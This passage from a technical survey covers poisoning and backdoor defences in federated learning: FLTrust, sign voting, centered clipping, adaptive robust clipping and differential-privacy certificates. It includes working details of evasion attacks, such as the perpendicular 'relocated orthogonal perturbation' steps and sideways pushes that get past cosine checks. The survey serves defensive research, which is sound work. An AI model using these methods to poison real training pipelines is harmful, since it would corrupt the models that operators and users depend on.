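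The server can also use the current model alone as the reference direction. *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr, 2023) compared the last layer of each update with that of the current model and removed clients whose cosine was unusually high. Honest updates tended to become nearly perpendicular to the model as training went on, while an attack that sent the reverse of the honest clients' mean update sharply raised the average cosine. The method recovered from this attack on CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious, while Krum did not. An attacker who knew the rule could presumably put the damage in earlier layers, which the server doesn't check.

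### FLTrust

In all the methods so far, attackers can influence the reference direction because it comes from the clients or from a model they helped train. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server its own reference. The operator collects a small, clean root dataset, for example by paying people to label some digits. In every round, the server trains the current model on this data as a client would and obtains its own update, u₀.

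The server then scores each client's update uᵢ by its cosine with u₀, replacing negative values with zero:

tᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀))

This is the client's trust score. Next, the server rescales every update to the norm of its own:

ūᵢ = uᵢ · ‖u₀‖/‖uᵢ‖

Finally, it takes the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust, and adds it to the model, multiplied by a learning rate:

u = (Σ tᵢūᵢ) / (Σ tᵢ)

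For example, let u₀ be (1, 0), and suppose three clients send (3, 4), (8, −6) and (−50, 0). Their cosines with u₀ are 0.6, 0.8 and −1, so their trust scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The third update therefore has no effect, whatever its length. Rescaling turns the first two updates into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Their weighted sum is (1, 0), and dividing by the total trust of 1.4 gives (0.71, 0).

If at least one client has a positive score, the formula's result is never longer than u₀, because it is an average of vectors of that length. Its inner product with u₀ is also always positive, because only updates with a positive cosine with u₀ get any weight. Attackers therefore can't make the model move against the server's own update, even if they control most of the clients. Krum and FLAME lack this guarantee because they depend on an honest majority.

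Unlike clipping, rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, but lengthening them made little difference. On handwritten digits, error rates were 5–6% with full rescaling and 6% when the server only shortened long updates. Removing the zero floor on trust scores raised the error rate to 28% without any attack and to at least 90% under every attack. A negative score reverses the client's update and can also bring the total trust close to zero, in which case dividing by that total makes the result very large.

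### Tests of FLTrust

Cao and colleagues used six datasets, in most cases with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. All clients took part in every round, and the root dataset contained 100 examples. When image data was split unevenly among clients, about half of each client's images typically came from one class.

The adaptive attack on FLTrust searches for the malicious directions that do the most damage under FLTrust's formula. It tries to push as many parameters as possible opposite to the way they would move without an attack. The attacker knows everything, including u₀ and every honest update. The table gives the error rates on five of the datasets.

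| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | Averaging, adaptive attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, uneven | 4% | 5% | 13% | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 11% | 90% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 18% | 90% | 20% |
| Phone sensor data | 3% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Tissue images | 10% | 10% | 14% | 13% |

FLTrust stayed within four points of averaging without an attack throughout. It withstood the adaptive attack with 40–60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset. It also held a boosted backdoor attack to a success rate of at most 3%, compared with 100% under plain averaging on several datasets. The backdoor result is less impressive than it looks, because the attack multiplied its updates by the number of clients and any norm cap would have removed that boost. Cao and colleagues compared FLTrust with averaging, Krum, trimmed mean and the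 median, but not with simple clipping.

The adaptive attack was probably weak too. The attacker started from an existing attack on trimmed mean and tried to improve it with 100 random changes of direction for each malicious client. So few changes are unlikely to find the most harmful direction in a network with more than 100,000 parameters. On all six datasets, FLTrust's error rate was the same to the nearest percentage point under the adaptive attack as under the original attack, so the search seems to have added nothing. The adaptive attack also aimed only to lower overall accuracy. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, and later researchers looked for them.

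A theorem for FLTrust also limits how far the model can end up from the best one, for any number of attackers. It assumes a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks don't have, and root data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Even with a perfect reference, one step of the proof allows the combined gradient to differ from the true one by twice the true gradient's length. A gradient of the same length pointing in the opposite direction would satisfy that limit, so the guarantee of a positive inner product with u₀ is more informative.

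### What the cosine leaves free

A positive inner product is a weak constraint in a space with many dimensions. Suppose a server rejects every update whose cosine with the reference is below 0.1. This looks strict, since random vectors in such a space are almost perpendicular. But an update of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1 can have a component of

√(1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

at right angles to the reference. The attacker gives up half a percent of the update's length and can point the rest in any of the perpendicular directions, including one that plants a backdoor.

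FLTrust does better than a threshold because a low cosine also means a low weight. If an attacker's update has cosine c, its weight is c and its sideways component after rescaling is √(1 − c²) · ‖u₀‖. Before the division by total trust, its sideways push is therefore

c · √(1 − c²) · ‖u₀‖

At c = 0.1, this is about 0.1‖u₀‖. It peaks at 0.5‖u₀‖ when c = 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees, and falls back to zero as c approaches 1.

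The division by total trust can give much of this back to the attackers, because honest clients may have low scores too. Suppose 80 honest clients each have a cosine of 0.3 with u₀, and their sideways components cancel. If 20 attackers all send the same update at 45 degrees, the total trust is 80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.71 = 38.1, and the attackers move the model sideways by

20 × 0.5 / 38.1 ≈ 0.26

times ‖u₀‖. With plain averaging and a norm cap of ‖u₀‖, the same attackers could have moved it by only 0.2‖u₀‖. FLTrust prevents them from pushing backwards, but in this example it lets them push further sideways, because each attacker has more than twice the trust of an honest client. If the honest cosines fall to 0.1, the sideways push rises to 0.45‖u₀‖.

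Attackers have to know u₀ well to reach 45 degrees. Those who don't can estimate it by training on their own clean data, and a group can pool its data to get a better estimate than one honest client's update provides.

Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, prove a related result for a single parameter. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, honest gradients have small entries there, and an attacker can reverse them while staying close to the reference elsewhere. Suppose the server's reference update and one honest client's update are (0.2, 0.98), and one attacker sends (−0.6, 0.8). The attacker's trust score is 0.66, so the weighted sum of the first entries is 0.2 − 0.66 × 0.6 ≈ −0.2. The first parameter moves the wrong way, although the combined update still points in nearly the same direction as the reference.

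### Comparing signs

A server can look for this kind of poisoning by checking each parameter separately. The sign of each entry in a client's update shows which way the update would move that parameter, not how far, so an attacker gains no extra votes by scaling up the update.

The robust learning rate, a defence proposed in 2020, counts how many clients agree on the sign of each parameter's update. If enough agree, the server applies the average as usual; otherwise it moves the parameter in the opposite direction, on the assumption that a minority is pushing it. SignGuard uses signs to judge whole clients instead. It calculates what share of each update's entries are positive, negative or zero, and looks for clients with unusual shares. Those shares don't depend on the update's length, but they don't show which parameters have which sign, so two very different updates can have the same shares.

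Wang and colleagues' invariant aggregator sets a parameter's change to zero if the clients' updates don't agree enough on its sign. For each remaining parameter, it takes a trimmed mean of the clients' values. Each step covers a weakness of the other. Suppose nine honest clients send 0.1 for some parameter and an attacker sends −100. The signs agree well enough that the parameter is kept, but a plain average would be about −9.9. The trimmed mean prevents this by discarding the −100.

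Suppose the loss is flat, and noise makes four honest clients send small positive values and four send small negative ones. Two attackers who also send small negative values can push the median below zero, and trimming may not remove them because their values aren't extreme. The signs split six to four in favor of negative, so a server that requires a larger majority doesn't change the parameter.

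Wang and colleagues report that, on data from phishing emails, CIFAR-10 images and tweets, the method lowered backdoor success by 61.6% on average compared with plain averaging and reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.2%. AlignIns, a later defence, combines sign agreement with cosine similarity.

The vote restricts attackers more than a cosine comparison does, because they need support for every parameter they want to change. They can still act where honest clients already agree, or where honest signs are so mixed that a few votes push the parameter past the threshold. The vote also treats an honest minority the same way as a malicious one, so if only two clients in ten have data that support a change, the server will block it.

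### Honest clients that disagree

Even clients with similar data can have low cosines. *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which all clients held equal amounts of data from the same distribution. After several rounds, even the highest cosine between their updates had dropped to near zero. The paper's explanation is that honest gradients shrink as the model converges. Shrinking alone can't change a cosine, but the gradient the clients share can shrink faster than the random differences between their samples. If that shared part is g and the random differences have typical length s, the cosine between two honest updates is about

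‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + s²)

When s is three times ‖g‖, the cosine similarity is 0.1. A fixed threshold that suits the start of training may therefore reject most honest clients near the end. Under FLTrust, low scores for honest clients also reduce the total trust, which increases the attackers' share of it.

Updates from honest clients can have a negative cosine when the clients hold different data. For example, a network that distinguishes ten classes might initially give each a probability of 0.1. A client that holds only images of class 1 would then push the output for class 1 up by 0.9 and each of the others down by 0.1, in units of the learning rate. A client that holds only class 2 would do the same for class 2. The inner product of these two vectors is −0.1 and both have a squared norm of 0.9, so their cosine is −0.11.

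The problem is much worse if the root dataset covers the other nine classes equally but has no images of class 1. The server's update then lowers the output for class 1 by 0.1 and raises each of the others by 0.011. This is exactly the opposite direction to the first client's update, so the cosine is −1. The calculation covers only the adjustable constants in the output layer at the start of training, and the updates may agree better on other parameters. But it shows how FLTrust can give a trust score of zero to the only client that could teach the model the missing class.

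Small root datasets can easily miss rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of it. Edge-case backdoors exploit the same kind of gap. Huang and colleagues argue, without testing it, that FLTrust can't stop these attacks because the root dataset probably lacks the unusual inputs they target.

Cao and colleagues found that 100 root examples were enough on handwritten digits, and that using 500 improved results only slightly. Those 100 examples equal about 0.2% of the number the clients held together, far less than the 2–15% that HaS-Nets needed. A model trained on the 100 examples alone had an error rate of 21%, so the root data can't replace the clients.

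The mix of classes in the root dataset mattered more than the number of examples. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the examples from a single class, which would make up 10% of a fair sample.

| Share from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
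| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate bias in the root dataset did little harm. With more bias, FLTrust usually stopped protecting the model before accuracy fell. When 60% of the root data came from one class, the CIFAR-10 model's error rate without an attack was only three percentage points higher than with a fair sample, but the adaptive attack raised it to 68%. An operator who judged the root dataset by the model's ordinary accuracy would have had little warning of this vulnerability.

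## What clipping guarantees, 2021–2025

A server with no clean data has no trusted reference direction. It can still use an aggregation rule whose output is provably close to the honest clients' average, whatever the attackers send. Clipping can be part of such a rule, but the guarantee depends on how the server caps the length of updates and which point it measures length from.

### Staying close to every possible honest average

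Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, use a definition called (f, κ)-robustness, which some of them had proposed a year earlier. Suppose n clients send vectors x₁, …, xₙ and at most f of the clients are malicious. The server doesn't know which ones, so any group of n − f clients could be the honest group. Let x̄ be the mean of such a group's vectors. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible vectors and every group of n − f clients,

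‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the group)

The average on the right is the group's variance, so the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. If all honest clients send the same vector, the variance is zero and the rule must return exactly that vector.

No rule can have an arbitrarily small κ. Suppose ten clients, two of them malicious, each send one number: eight send 0 and two send 1. If the eight are honest, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest clients could instead be the two that sent 1 and six of those that sent 0. Their numbers have mean 0.25 and variance 0.1875, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. κ is therefore at least 1/3 here, and at least f/(n − 2f) in general.

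The definition limits the error in every direction, because no component of a vector is longer than the vector. It places no condition on the direction of any single update. Suppose honest updates typically lie at a distance of 1 from their mean. With κ = 1/3, the error is at most 0.58. The result then points within 17 degrees of the honest mean if that mean has length 2, but it can point anywhere, even in the opposite direction, if the mean has length 0.5.

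The values of κ proved for practical rules are larger. Allouah and colleagues cite a bound for trimmed mean, MultiKrum and two kinds of median, each applied after a step that averages every vector with its nearest neighbours. For ten clients and two attackers, the bound gives a κ of about 5.6, which allows an error of 2.4 in the same example. The guarantee therefore constrains direction only if the honest mean is longer than 2.4.

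### Centered clipping

*A Little Is Enough* had shown that attackers can push in the same direction every round even when the error in each round is limited. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness affects every rule that doesn't track which client sent what in earlier rounds. Even with a bowl-shaped loss and clients that all sample from the same data, such a rule can leave an error that further training can't remove. The error grows in proportion to the attackers' share of the clients and to the variance of the honest gradients.

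Their remedy has two parts. One is momentum, a running average that each client keeps of its own gradients and sends in place of the latest one:

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ

With β = 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. If the model changes little over that time, the random part of an honest client's vector shrinks to about 23% of its former size. An attacker's deviation doesn't shrink if it points the same way every round. A deviation that used to be one standard deviation, small enough to blend in with the honest vectors, is now more than four. The attacker can blend in again by making the deviation smaller, but then it does less damage.

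The other part is centered clipping. The server keeps a reference vector v, normally the combined update from the previous round, and clips each client's difference from v instead of the client's vector itself:

v′ = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here τ is the largest difference the server allows, and v′ is both the new combined update and the next round's reference. Suppose v is (10, 0), nine honest clients also send (10, 0), and an attacker sends (−10, 0). An ordinary norm cap of 10 would leave the attacker's vector unchanged, and the average would be (8, 0). Centered clipping with τ = 1 shrinks the attacker's difference of (−20, 0) to (−1, 0), so v′ is (9.9, 0).

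Clipping each update to within a distance τ of a reference vector v also restricts the update's direction, unlike an ordinary cap on length, provided that v is longer than τ. If v is (10, 0) and τ is 1, for example, a clipped update can't point more than 6 degrees away from v. How useful this restriction is depends on the quality of v, which the attackers help to compute.

Karimireddy and colleagues give a guarantee for malicious shares δ of up to 10%. Let ρ² be a limit on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, and let x̄ be the honest mean. If the server starts from v₀ and repeats the clipping step l times on the same vectors, with suitable values of τ, then

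E‖v_l − x̄‖² ≤ 3(9.7δ)ˡ · E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000δρ²

The first term is the error from the starting point, which shrinks with each step, and the second is the error that remains. If v₀ is within about ρ of the honest mean, one step is enough for a guarantee of this kind.

The constants are very loose. With 10% of clients malicious, the second term allows an error of 20ρ, twenty times the distance between two honest vectors. The term falls below ρ only when fewer than one client in 4,000 is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the constants.

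Their result for training as a whole is more encouraging. After T rounds with momentum and any suitably robust rule, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of the order of

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ))

where σ² is the variance of an honest gradient. This goes to zero as T grows, so the attackers can delay training but can't permanently stop it from reaching a point where the loss is flat. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the formula implies about eleven times as many rounds for the same accuracy, leaving out constants.

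Both results require that honest clients draw from the same data and that the attackers be the same clients throughout. If different clients could be malicious in each round, the earlier impossibility result would apply to every method. Momentum suits a small group of machines that take part in every round better than a phone network, where a client may return after 10,000 rounds with a very old momentum average.

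Karimireddy and colleagues tested several rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five clients (20%) were malicious in most tests, and 11 (44%) were in the test that used the reversed-mean attack from *Fall of Empires*. Centered clipping with momentum did best in almost every case and often performed nearly as well as training without attackers. Both shares are well above the 10% that the theorem covers, so it doesn't explain these results.

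Centered clipping also did well in a test without attackers, on handwritten digits where half of the images showed one digit and a quarter showed another. Models trained with Krum or either of two median-based rules learned only those two digits and reached 75% accuracy, because the rules discarded the gradients from the rarer digits as outliers. Centered clipping kept part of every gradient, so its model learned the rarer digits too.

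### An attack at right angles

Centered clipping works well against attackers who aim at the current honest mean, because their vectors are far from the server's reference. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, point out that attackers can instead aim at the reference, which any client can calculate by dividing the difference between the last two models by the learning rate.

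The clipping step looks only at how far a vector lies from the reference, not at the angle of the difference. An attacker can therefore add a difference of length τ in whatever direction does the most harm, and the server will accept all of it. In the attack that Özfatura and colleagues designed, called relocated orthogonal perturbation, the malicious clients do the following in each round:

1. They form a target vector, which is mostly the server's reference with a small share of the current honest mean.
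2. They take a fixed vector whose entries are all 1 and remove the part that lies along the target. What remains is at right angles to the target.
3. They rescale this remainder to length 1, add it to the reference and send the result.

Attackers who can't see honest updates can use the reference alone as the target, which worked nearly as well.

The perpendicular direction hardly changes between rounds, because the attackers always start from the same vector and the reference moves slowly. An attack can fail without this consistency. When Özfatura and colleagues repeated the *A Little Is Enough* attack against trimmed mean but reversed the sign of the deviation every other round, training converged normally. The cosine between the original attack's deviations in successive rounds was 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with β = 0.99, so momentum helps attackers keep to one direction but also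 makes them easier to spot.

A simplified calculation shows why a smaller τ may not reduce the drift attackers cause. Suppose there are 20 honest clients and five attackers, τ is 1, and honest vectors lie 4 away from the reference. The attackers together push the average by 5 × 1/25 = 0.2 per round. Once the reference has drifted by a in their direction, the honest clients pull it back, but the server has clipped their differences from the reference to a quarter of their length, so their combined pull is (20/25) × a/4 = 0.2a. The drift stops when a reaches 1. If τ is 0.1 instead, both the push and the pull are a tenth as strong, so the drift again stops at 1. A smaller τ reduces the drift only if honest vectors already lie within τ of the reference.

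The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under centered clipping with τ = 1, when five of 25 clients were malicious and all clients held similar data.

| Momentum β | *A Little Is Enough* | *Fall of Empires* | Perpendicular attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.9% | 68.3% | 22.8% |
| 0.9 | 80.1% | 86.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.99 | 84.6% | 85.8% | 48.9% |

Momentum nearly neutralised the two older attacks, as Karimireddy and colleagues had found, but the new one still lowered the model's accuracy by more than 35 points. Reducing τ to 0.1 lowered accuracy slightly at β = 0 and β = 0.9 but raised it to 64.8% at β = 0.99. This fits the calculation, since strong momentum brings honest vectors closer together, so τ = 1 may be larger than necessary.

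These tests again used a larger share of attackers than the theorem covers. With two attackers among 25 clients, or 8%, and β = 0.9, accuracy was 80.0%, about seven points lower than under a simple attack with false labels. With the same number of attackers but uneven data across clients, a case the theorem doesn't cover, accuracy fell to 63.0%.

Rejecting updates that point away from the server's reference would have made matters worse, because it would have removed honest clients first. At τ = 1 and β = 0.9, the average honest vector had a cosine of 0.07 with the reference, while the poisoned one had a cosine of 0.44. The poisoned vector aligned more closely with the reference because attackers add a perpendicular difference to a copy of it, while honest clients send vectors computed from their own data.

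Özfatura and colleagues propose making the reference harder to predict. Their server sorts clients by their cosine similarity to the reference and forms small groups that each mix high and low values. It then clips each group's average in turn, using the result as the reference for the next group. With β = 0.9, accuracy came close to the level without attackers. The tests included existing attacks, such as the one that targets the old reference, but no attack redesigned for the new procedure.

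### Why a fixed cap breaks the guarantee

Allouah and colleagues prove that if a server clips every vector to a fixed norm cap and then applies a robust aggregation rule, the combination isn't (f, κ)-robust for any κ, however good the rule is.

Suppose all honest clients send the same vector, which has norm 10, and the cap is 1. The honest variance is zero, and so is κ times that variance, so a robust rule would have to return that vector exactly, whatever the value of κ. After clipping, every vector has norm at most 1. If the rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input, its result also has norm at most 1 and is at least 9 away from the honest mean. The same argument works for any fixed cap, since the honest vector can always be longer.

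In this example the result still points the right way, and training only slows down. Clipping does more harm when honest gradients differ in length, because it then reweights them and can change the direction of their average. Centered clipping with a fixed τ also fails the definition. If all honest clients send the server's reference, f attackers can still move the result by fτ/n, even though the honest variance is zero.

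Experiments by Allouah and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They trained a model on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of essentially one digit, and three attackers. The server averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, then took a trimmed mean. Clipping at a fixed cap of 2 protected the model when attackers reversed the sign of the honest mean, but failed completely when they trained on false labels.

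The best cap also depended on the data and the number of attackers. In tests with 15 clients, three of them malicious, a cap of 2 did better than a cap of 20 when the clients' data was fairly uneven, but worse when it was extremely uneven. With a fourth attacker and fairly uneven data, accuracy under the cap of 2 fell below 50%. Allouah and colleagues explain that a successful attack pushes the model to a point where honest gradients are long. A low cap then shortens the gradients that would correct the damage. A server can't choose the cap to suit the attack, because it doesn't know which attack to expect.

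### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Allouah and colleagues' alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), sets the cap from the vectors themselves in every round:

1. The server ranks the n vectors by norm, from longest to shortest.
2. It calculates k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down.
3. It clips the k longest vectors to the norm of the next one in the ranking.
4. It passes all the vectors to a robust aggregation rule.

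With ten clients and two attackers, k is 2 × 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, which rounds down to 3, so the server clips the three longest vectors to the norm of the fourth. If the norms are 100, 40, 9, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, the first three become 6. If the attackers sent the two longest vectors, the server has also shortened an honest vector from 9 to 6.

The attackers can't raise the cap above the longest honest norm. Two attackers can occupy at most two of the top four places, so at least one honest norm is always as large as the cap. By sending very short vectors, they can lower the cap only to the fourth-largest honest norm, and the server then clips three of the eight honest vectors. When all eight honest clients send the same vector of norm 10, the cap is always 10 and the server leaves the honest vectors unchanged.

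The server still needs the robust rule in the last step. If eight honest clients send (10, 0) and two attackers send (−10, 0), all the norms are equal, so ARC changes nothing. A plain average then gives (6, 0), an error of 4 even though the honest clients all agree. The median of each coordinate gives (10, 0).

If a rule is (f, κ)-robust, adding ARC makes it (f, κ + 2f/(n − 2f))-robust. Since κ is at least f/(n − 2f), the new constant is at most three times the old one. The rule therefore stays robust, but its proven guarantee is slightly weaker. For ten clients, two attackers and the proven κ of 5.6, the new constant is 6.2, and the largest possible error rises by about 6%.

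With ARC, the server's result is never longer than the longest honest vector, a limit that the aggregation rules alone don't provide. Suppose two honest clients send (0, 1) and (1, 0), and an attacker sends (1, 1). Taking the median of each coordinate gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41, although both honest vectors have length 1. ARC would first clip the attacker's vector to length 1.

With ARC, a step can't be longer than the learning rate times the longest honest gradient. If training starts where honest gradients are short, the attackers can't move the model far in one round, and honest gradients can grow only at a limited rate from round to round. Without ARC, a long step could take the model to a region where honest gradients are long and disagree more, which would let the attackers influence the next update more.

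Allouah and colleagues formalize this by proving that ARC can beat a known lower limit on the final error if training starts from short gradients. The limit still holds, because it applies to the worst case across all starting points. But the improvement requires the share of attackers to be extremely close to the highest share that other methods can tolerate. If that highest share is a third, for example, the theorem guarantees an error of half the limit only with more than 5,000 clients. The experiments had at most 19 clients, so the theorem supports the general explanation but doesn't account for the size of the gains.

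Those gains were large when clients' data differed strongly. For each setting, Allouah and colleagues ran five attacks: sign flipping, false labels, mimicking an honest client, and tuned versions of the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*. They reported the result of the most damaging one. The table gives this worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one attacker among 17 clients. They applied every rule after the step that averages nearest neighbours. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

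| Aggregation rule | Uneven data, no clipping | Uneven data, ARC | Very uneven data, no clipping | Very uneven data, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Median of each coordinate | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| MultiKrum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 76.5% on the uneven data and 70% on the very uneven data. ARC made the four rules nearly equal, which suggests that long updates had caused most of the differences between them.

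The digit experiments, with ten honest clients, showed a similar pattern. With one attacker and mildly uneven data, ARC made little difference. With more uneven data, it raised worst-case accuracy from below 65% to almost 98%. When each honest client held essentially one digit, the rules reached about 15% without clipping and more than 85% with ARC. ARC also helped on mildly uneven data when there were many attackers, raising accuracy from below 40% to over 80% with seven.

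Allouah and colleagues checked their explanation by multiplying the model's starting parameters by larger and larger factors, which made the starting point worse. ARC's advantage of about 70 points in the most uneven setting shrank as the factor grew and disappeared at a factor of 5, where training did badly even without attackers.

Two choices make the results look somewhat better than an operator could expect. The reported accuracy is the highest reached during training, so a model that later collapsed would still score well. The server was also given the exact number of attackers, f. An operator who set f too low could let the attackers take all the top places in the ranking and choose the cap.

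### Rounds with a malicious majority

All these guarantees hold only if honest clients outnumber malicious ones in each round. When a federated server picks a small random sample of clients, most of them can be malicious by chance. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks five per round, at least three will be malicious in about 5% of rounds. Rules that rely on an honest majority can't limit the damage in those rounds.

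Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, solve this problem by clipping gradient differences. The server keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In most rounds each client calculates how much its gradient has changed since the previous model, and the server adds a robust combination of these changes to its estimate. It clips each change to

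λ = α‖w′ − w‖

where w and w′ are the last two models and α is a constant.

The cap works because an honest client's gradient changes by at most L times the distance between the two models, where L is the smoothness constant of the loss. Setting α = L therefore leaves every honest change intact. For example, if L is 10 and the model has just moved by 0.01, no honest gradient can have changed by more than 0.1. Even if every client in the sample is malicious, an aggregation rule that never returns a vector longer than its longest input can't move the server's estimate by more than 0.1.

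An ordinary cap on whole gradients would have to be as large as a typical gradient, say 5. A malicious majority could then replace the server's update with any vector of length 5. The cap on differences also shrinks as the model's steps get shorter, so it doesn't become too loose late in training.

Small errors could still add up over many bad rounds. To prevent this, the server occasionally asks clients for complete gradients and builds a new estimate from them. It doesn't clip in those rounds, so a malicious majority could still choose the estimate, but the server can use a larger sample to make such a majority unlikely or impossible. This method requires clients to sometimes compute gradients on all of their data, and to compute gradients at two models instead of one in the other rounds. Someone must also choose α, although nobody knows the true L of a large neural network. If α is too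 low, the server clips honest changes, and if it is too high, attackers can shift the estimate further.

### What heterogeneity makes unavoidable

Momentum reduces the random differences that come from small batches, but it can't remove differences between clients' data. Averaging for longer only improves a client's estimate of its own gradient.

The earlier example with ten numbers shows why some error must remain. Suppose a model has one parameter, and eight clients' data favours the value 0 while two clients' data favours 1. If the two are attackers, the best value is 0. If they are honest and two of the others are attackers, the best value is the honest average, 0.25. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so under any rule its choice will be at least 0.125 from the best value in at least one case, regardless of the number of rounds or the amount of data per client.

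Allouah and colleagues cite a general version of this limit. Suppose the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean is at most G² + B² times the squared length of the mean gradient. Here G measures disagreement that remains even where the mean gradient is zero, and B measures disagreement that grows with the gradient. For some problems of this kind, no method can guarantee a final squared gradient below

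(1/4) · fG² / (n − (2 + B²)f)

and no method can guarantee anything once the attackers' share reaches 1/(2 + B²). With ten clients, two attackers and B = 1, the limit is G²/8. The tolerable share in that case is a third, compared with a half when B is 0. These are worst cases over all starting points, which is how ARC can sometimes do better.

A backdoor can fit inside an error that looks small by these measures. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates typically deviate from their mean by 0.001 in each, for a total variance of 1. If two of ten clients are attackers, the best possible κ is 1/3. The guarantee then still allows an error of length 0.58, and all of it can lie in one direction. Honest updates differ from their mean by only about 0.001 in a typical direction, so the attackers could move the result almost 600 times that far in a direction of their choice.

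The guarantees for training as a whole don't close this gap, because they establish only that the gradient of the honest clients' loss becomes small. The gradient can be small whether or not the model contains a backdoor on inputs that honest clients don't hold. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem and call them an open challenge. The experiments with centered clipping and ARC used attacks on overall accuracy and never measured whether a backdoor survived.

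## Certified limits on poisoned training, 2019–2025

A certificate covers every attack within stated limits, such as ten replaced training examples, whereas tests of a defence cover only the attacks that someone has tried. Robust aggregation guarantees that a server's update stays close to the average of the honest updates, but this leaves room for a backdoor. Certificates for whole training runs apply to the finished model, so in principle they can rule out a backdoor.

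### Limits from differential privacy

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses differential privacy to limit what an attacker can achieve with k poisoned examples. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomised training algorithm T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

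P(T(A) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(T(B) ∈ S) + δ

S could be the set of all models that contain a certain backdoor. Suppose first that δ is 0. An attacker who turns the clean dataset D into D′ by changing k examples can do so one example at a time, and each change multiplies the probability by at most exp(ε). Therefore

P(T(D′) ∈ S) ≤ exp(kε) · P(T(D) ∈ S)

The same reasoning applies to the models outside S, so the probability that the attack fails is at least exp(−kε) times what it was on clean data. Likewise, if J is the expected value of a non-negative quantity that the attacker wants to reduce, then J(D′) ≥ exp(−kε) · J(D).

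The table shows the highest success rate these inequalities allow when training on clean data produces a model in S 1% of the time.

| Poisoned examples | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 2.7% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 7.4% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The limit depends on the product kε, where k is the number of changed examples and ε is the privacy parameter. It is useful while kε is below about 2 and almost worthless by 5, so at ε = 1 it protects against two or three examples. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise and therefore needs a positive δ, whose contribution grows with k and equals δ(exp(kε) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this adds about 13 percentage points by the tenth example.

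The limit holds for any k examples, so an attacker can't get around it by aligning the poisoned gradients. But it requires enough noise to hide k aligned examples, and Hong and colleagues had found that noise on that scale ruins accuracy. The limit also applies to probabilities over many training runs, so a developer who trains one model can't use it to tell whether the attack succeeded.

### Noise on the parameters

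In *CRFL*, a 2021 paper on federated learning, the server clips the whole model's parameter vector in each round, rather than each client's update, and adds Gaussian noise to it. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions. The certificate guarantees that the result of the vote on that input would have been the same without the attack, provided the attackers' changes to their training data are smaller than some radius. The radius grows with the noise and the winning margin, and shrinks if there are more attackers or they boost their updates more.

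In a simplified calculation, an attack moves the final parameters by a distance d, and the noise in the copies has standard deviation σ for each parameter. If 90% of the copies vote for one class, more than half of the clean model's copies would have done so too, as long as d is below 1.28σ. With σ = 0.01, the attack can move the model by up to 0.0128 in any direction without changing the vote. But a single attacker among 30 clients under a cap of 3 can move it by 0.1 in one round, nearly eight times as far. CRFL's analysis is more favourable because it accounts for the clipping and noise in later rounds, which reduce the difference between the poisoned and clean models, but it assumes that the attackers act in only one round.

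### An interval for every parameter

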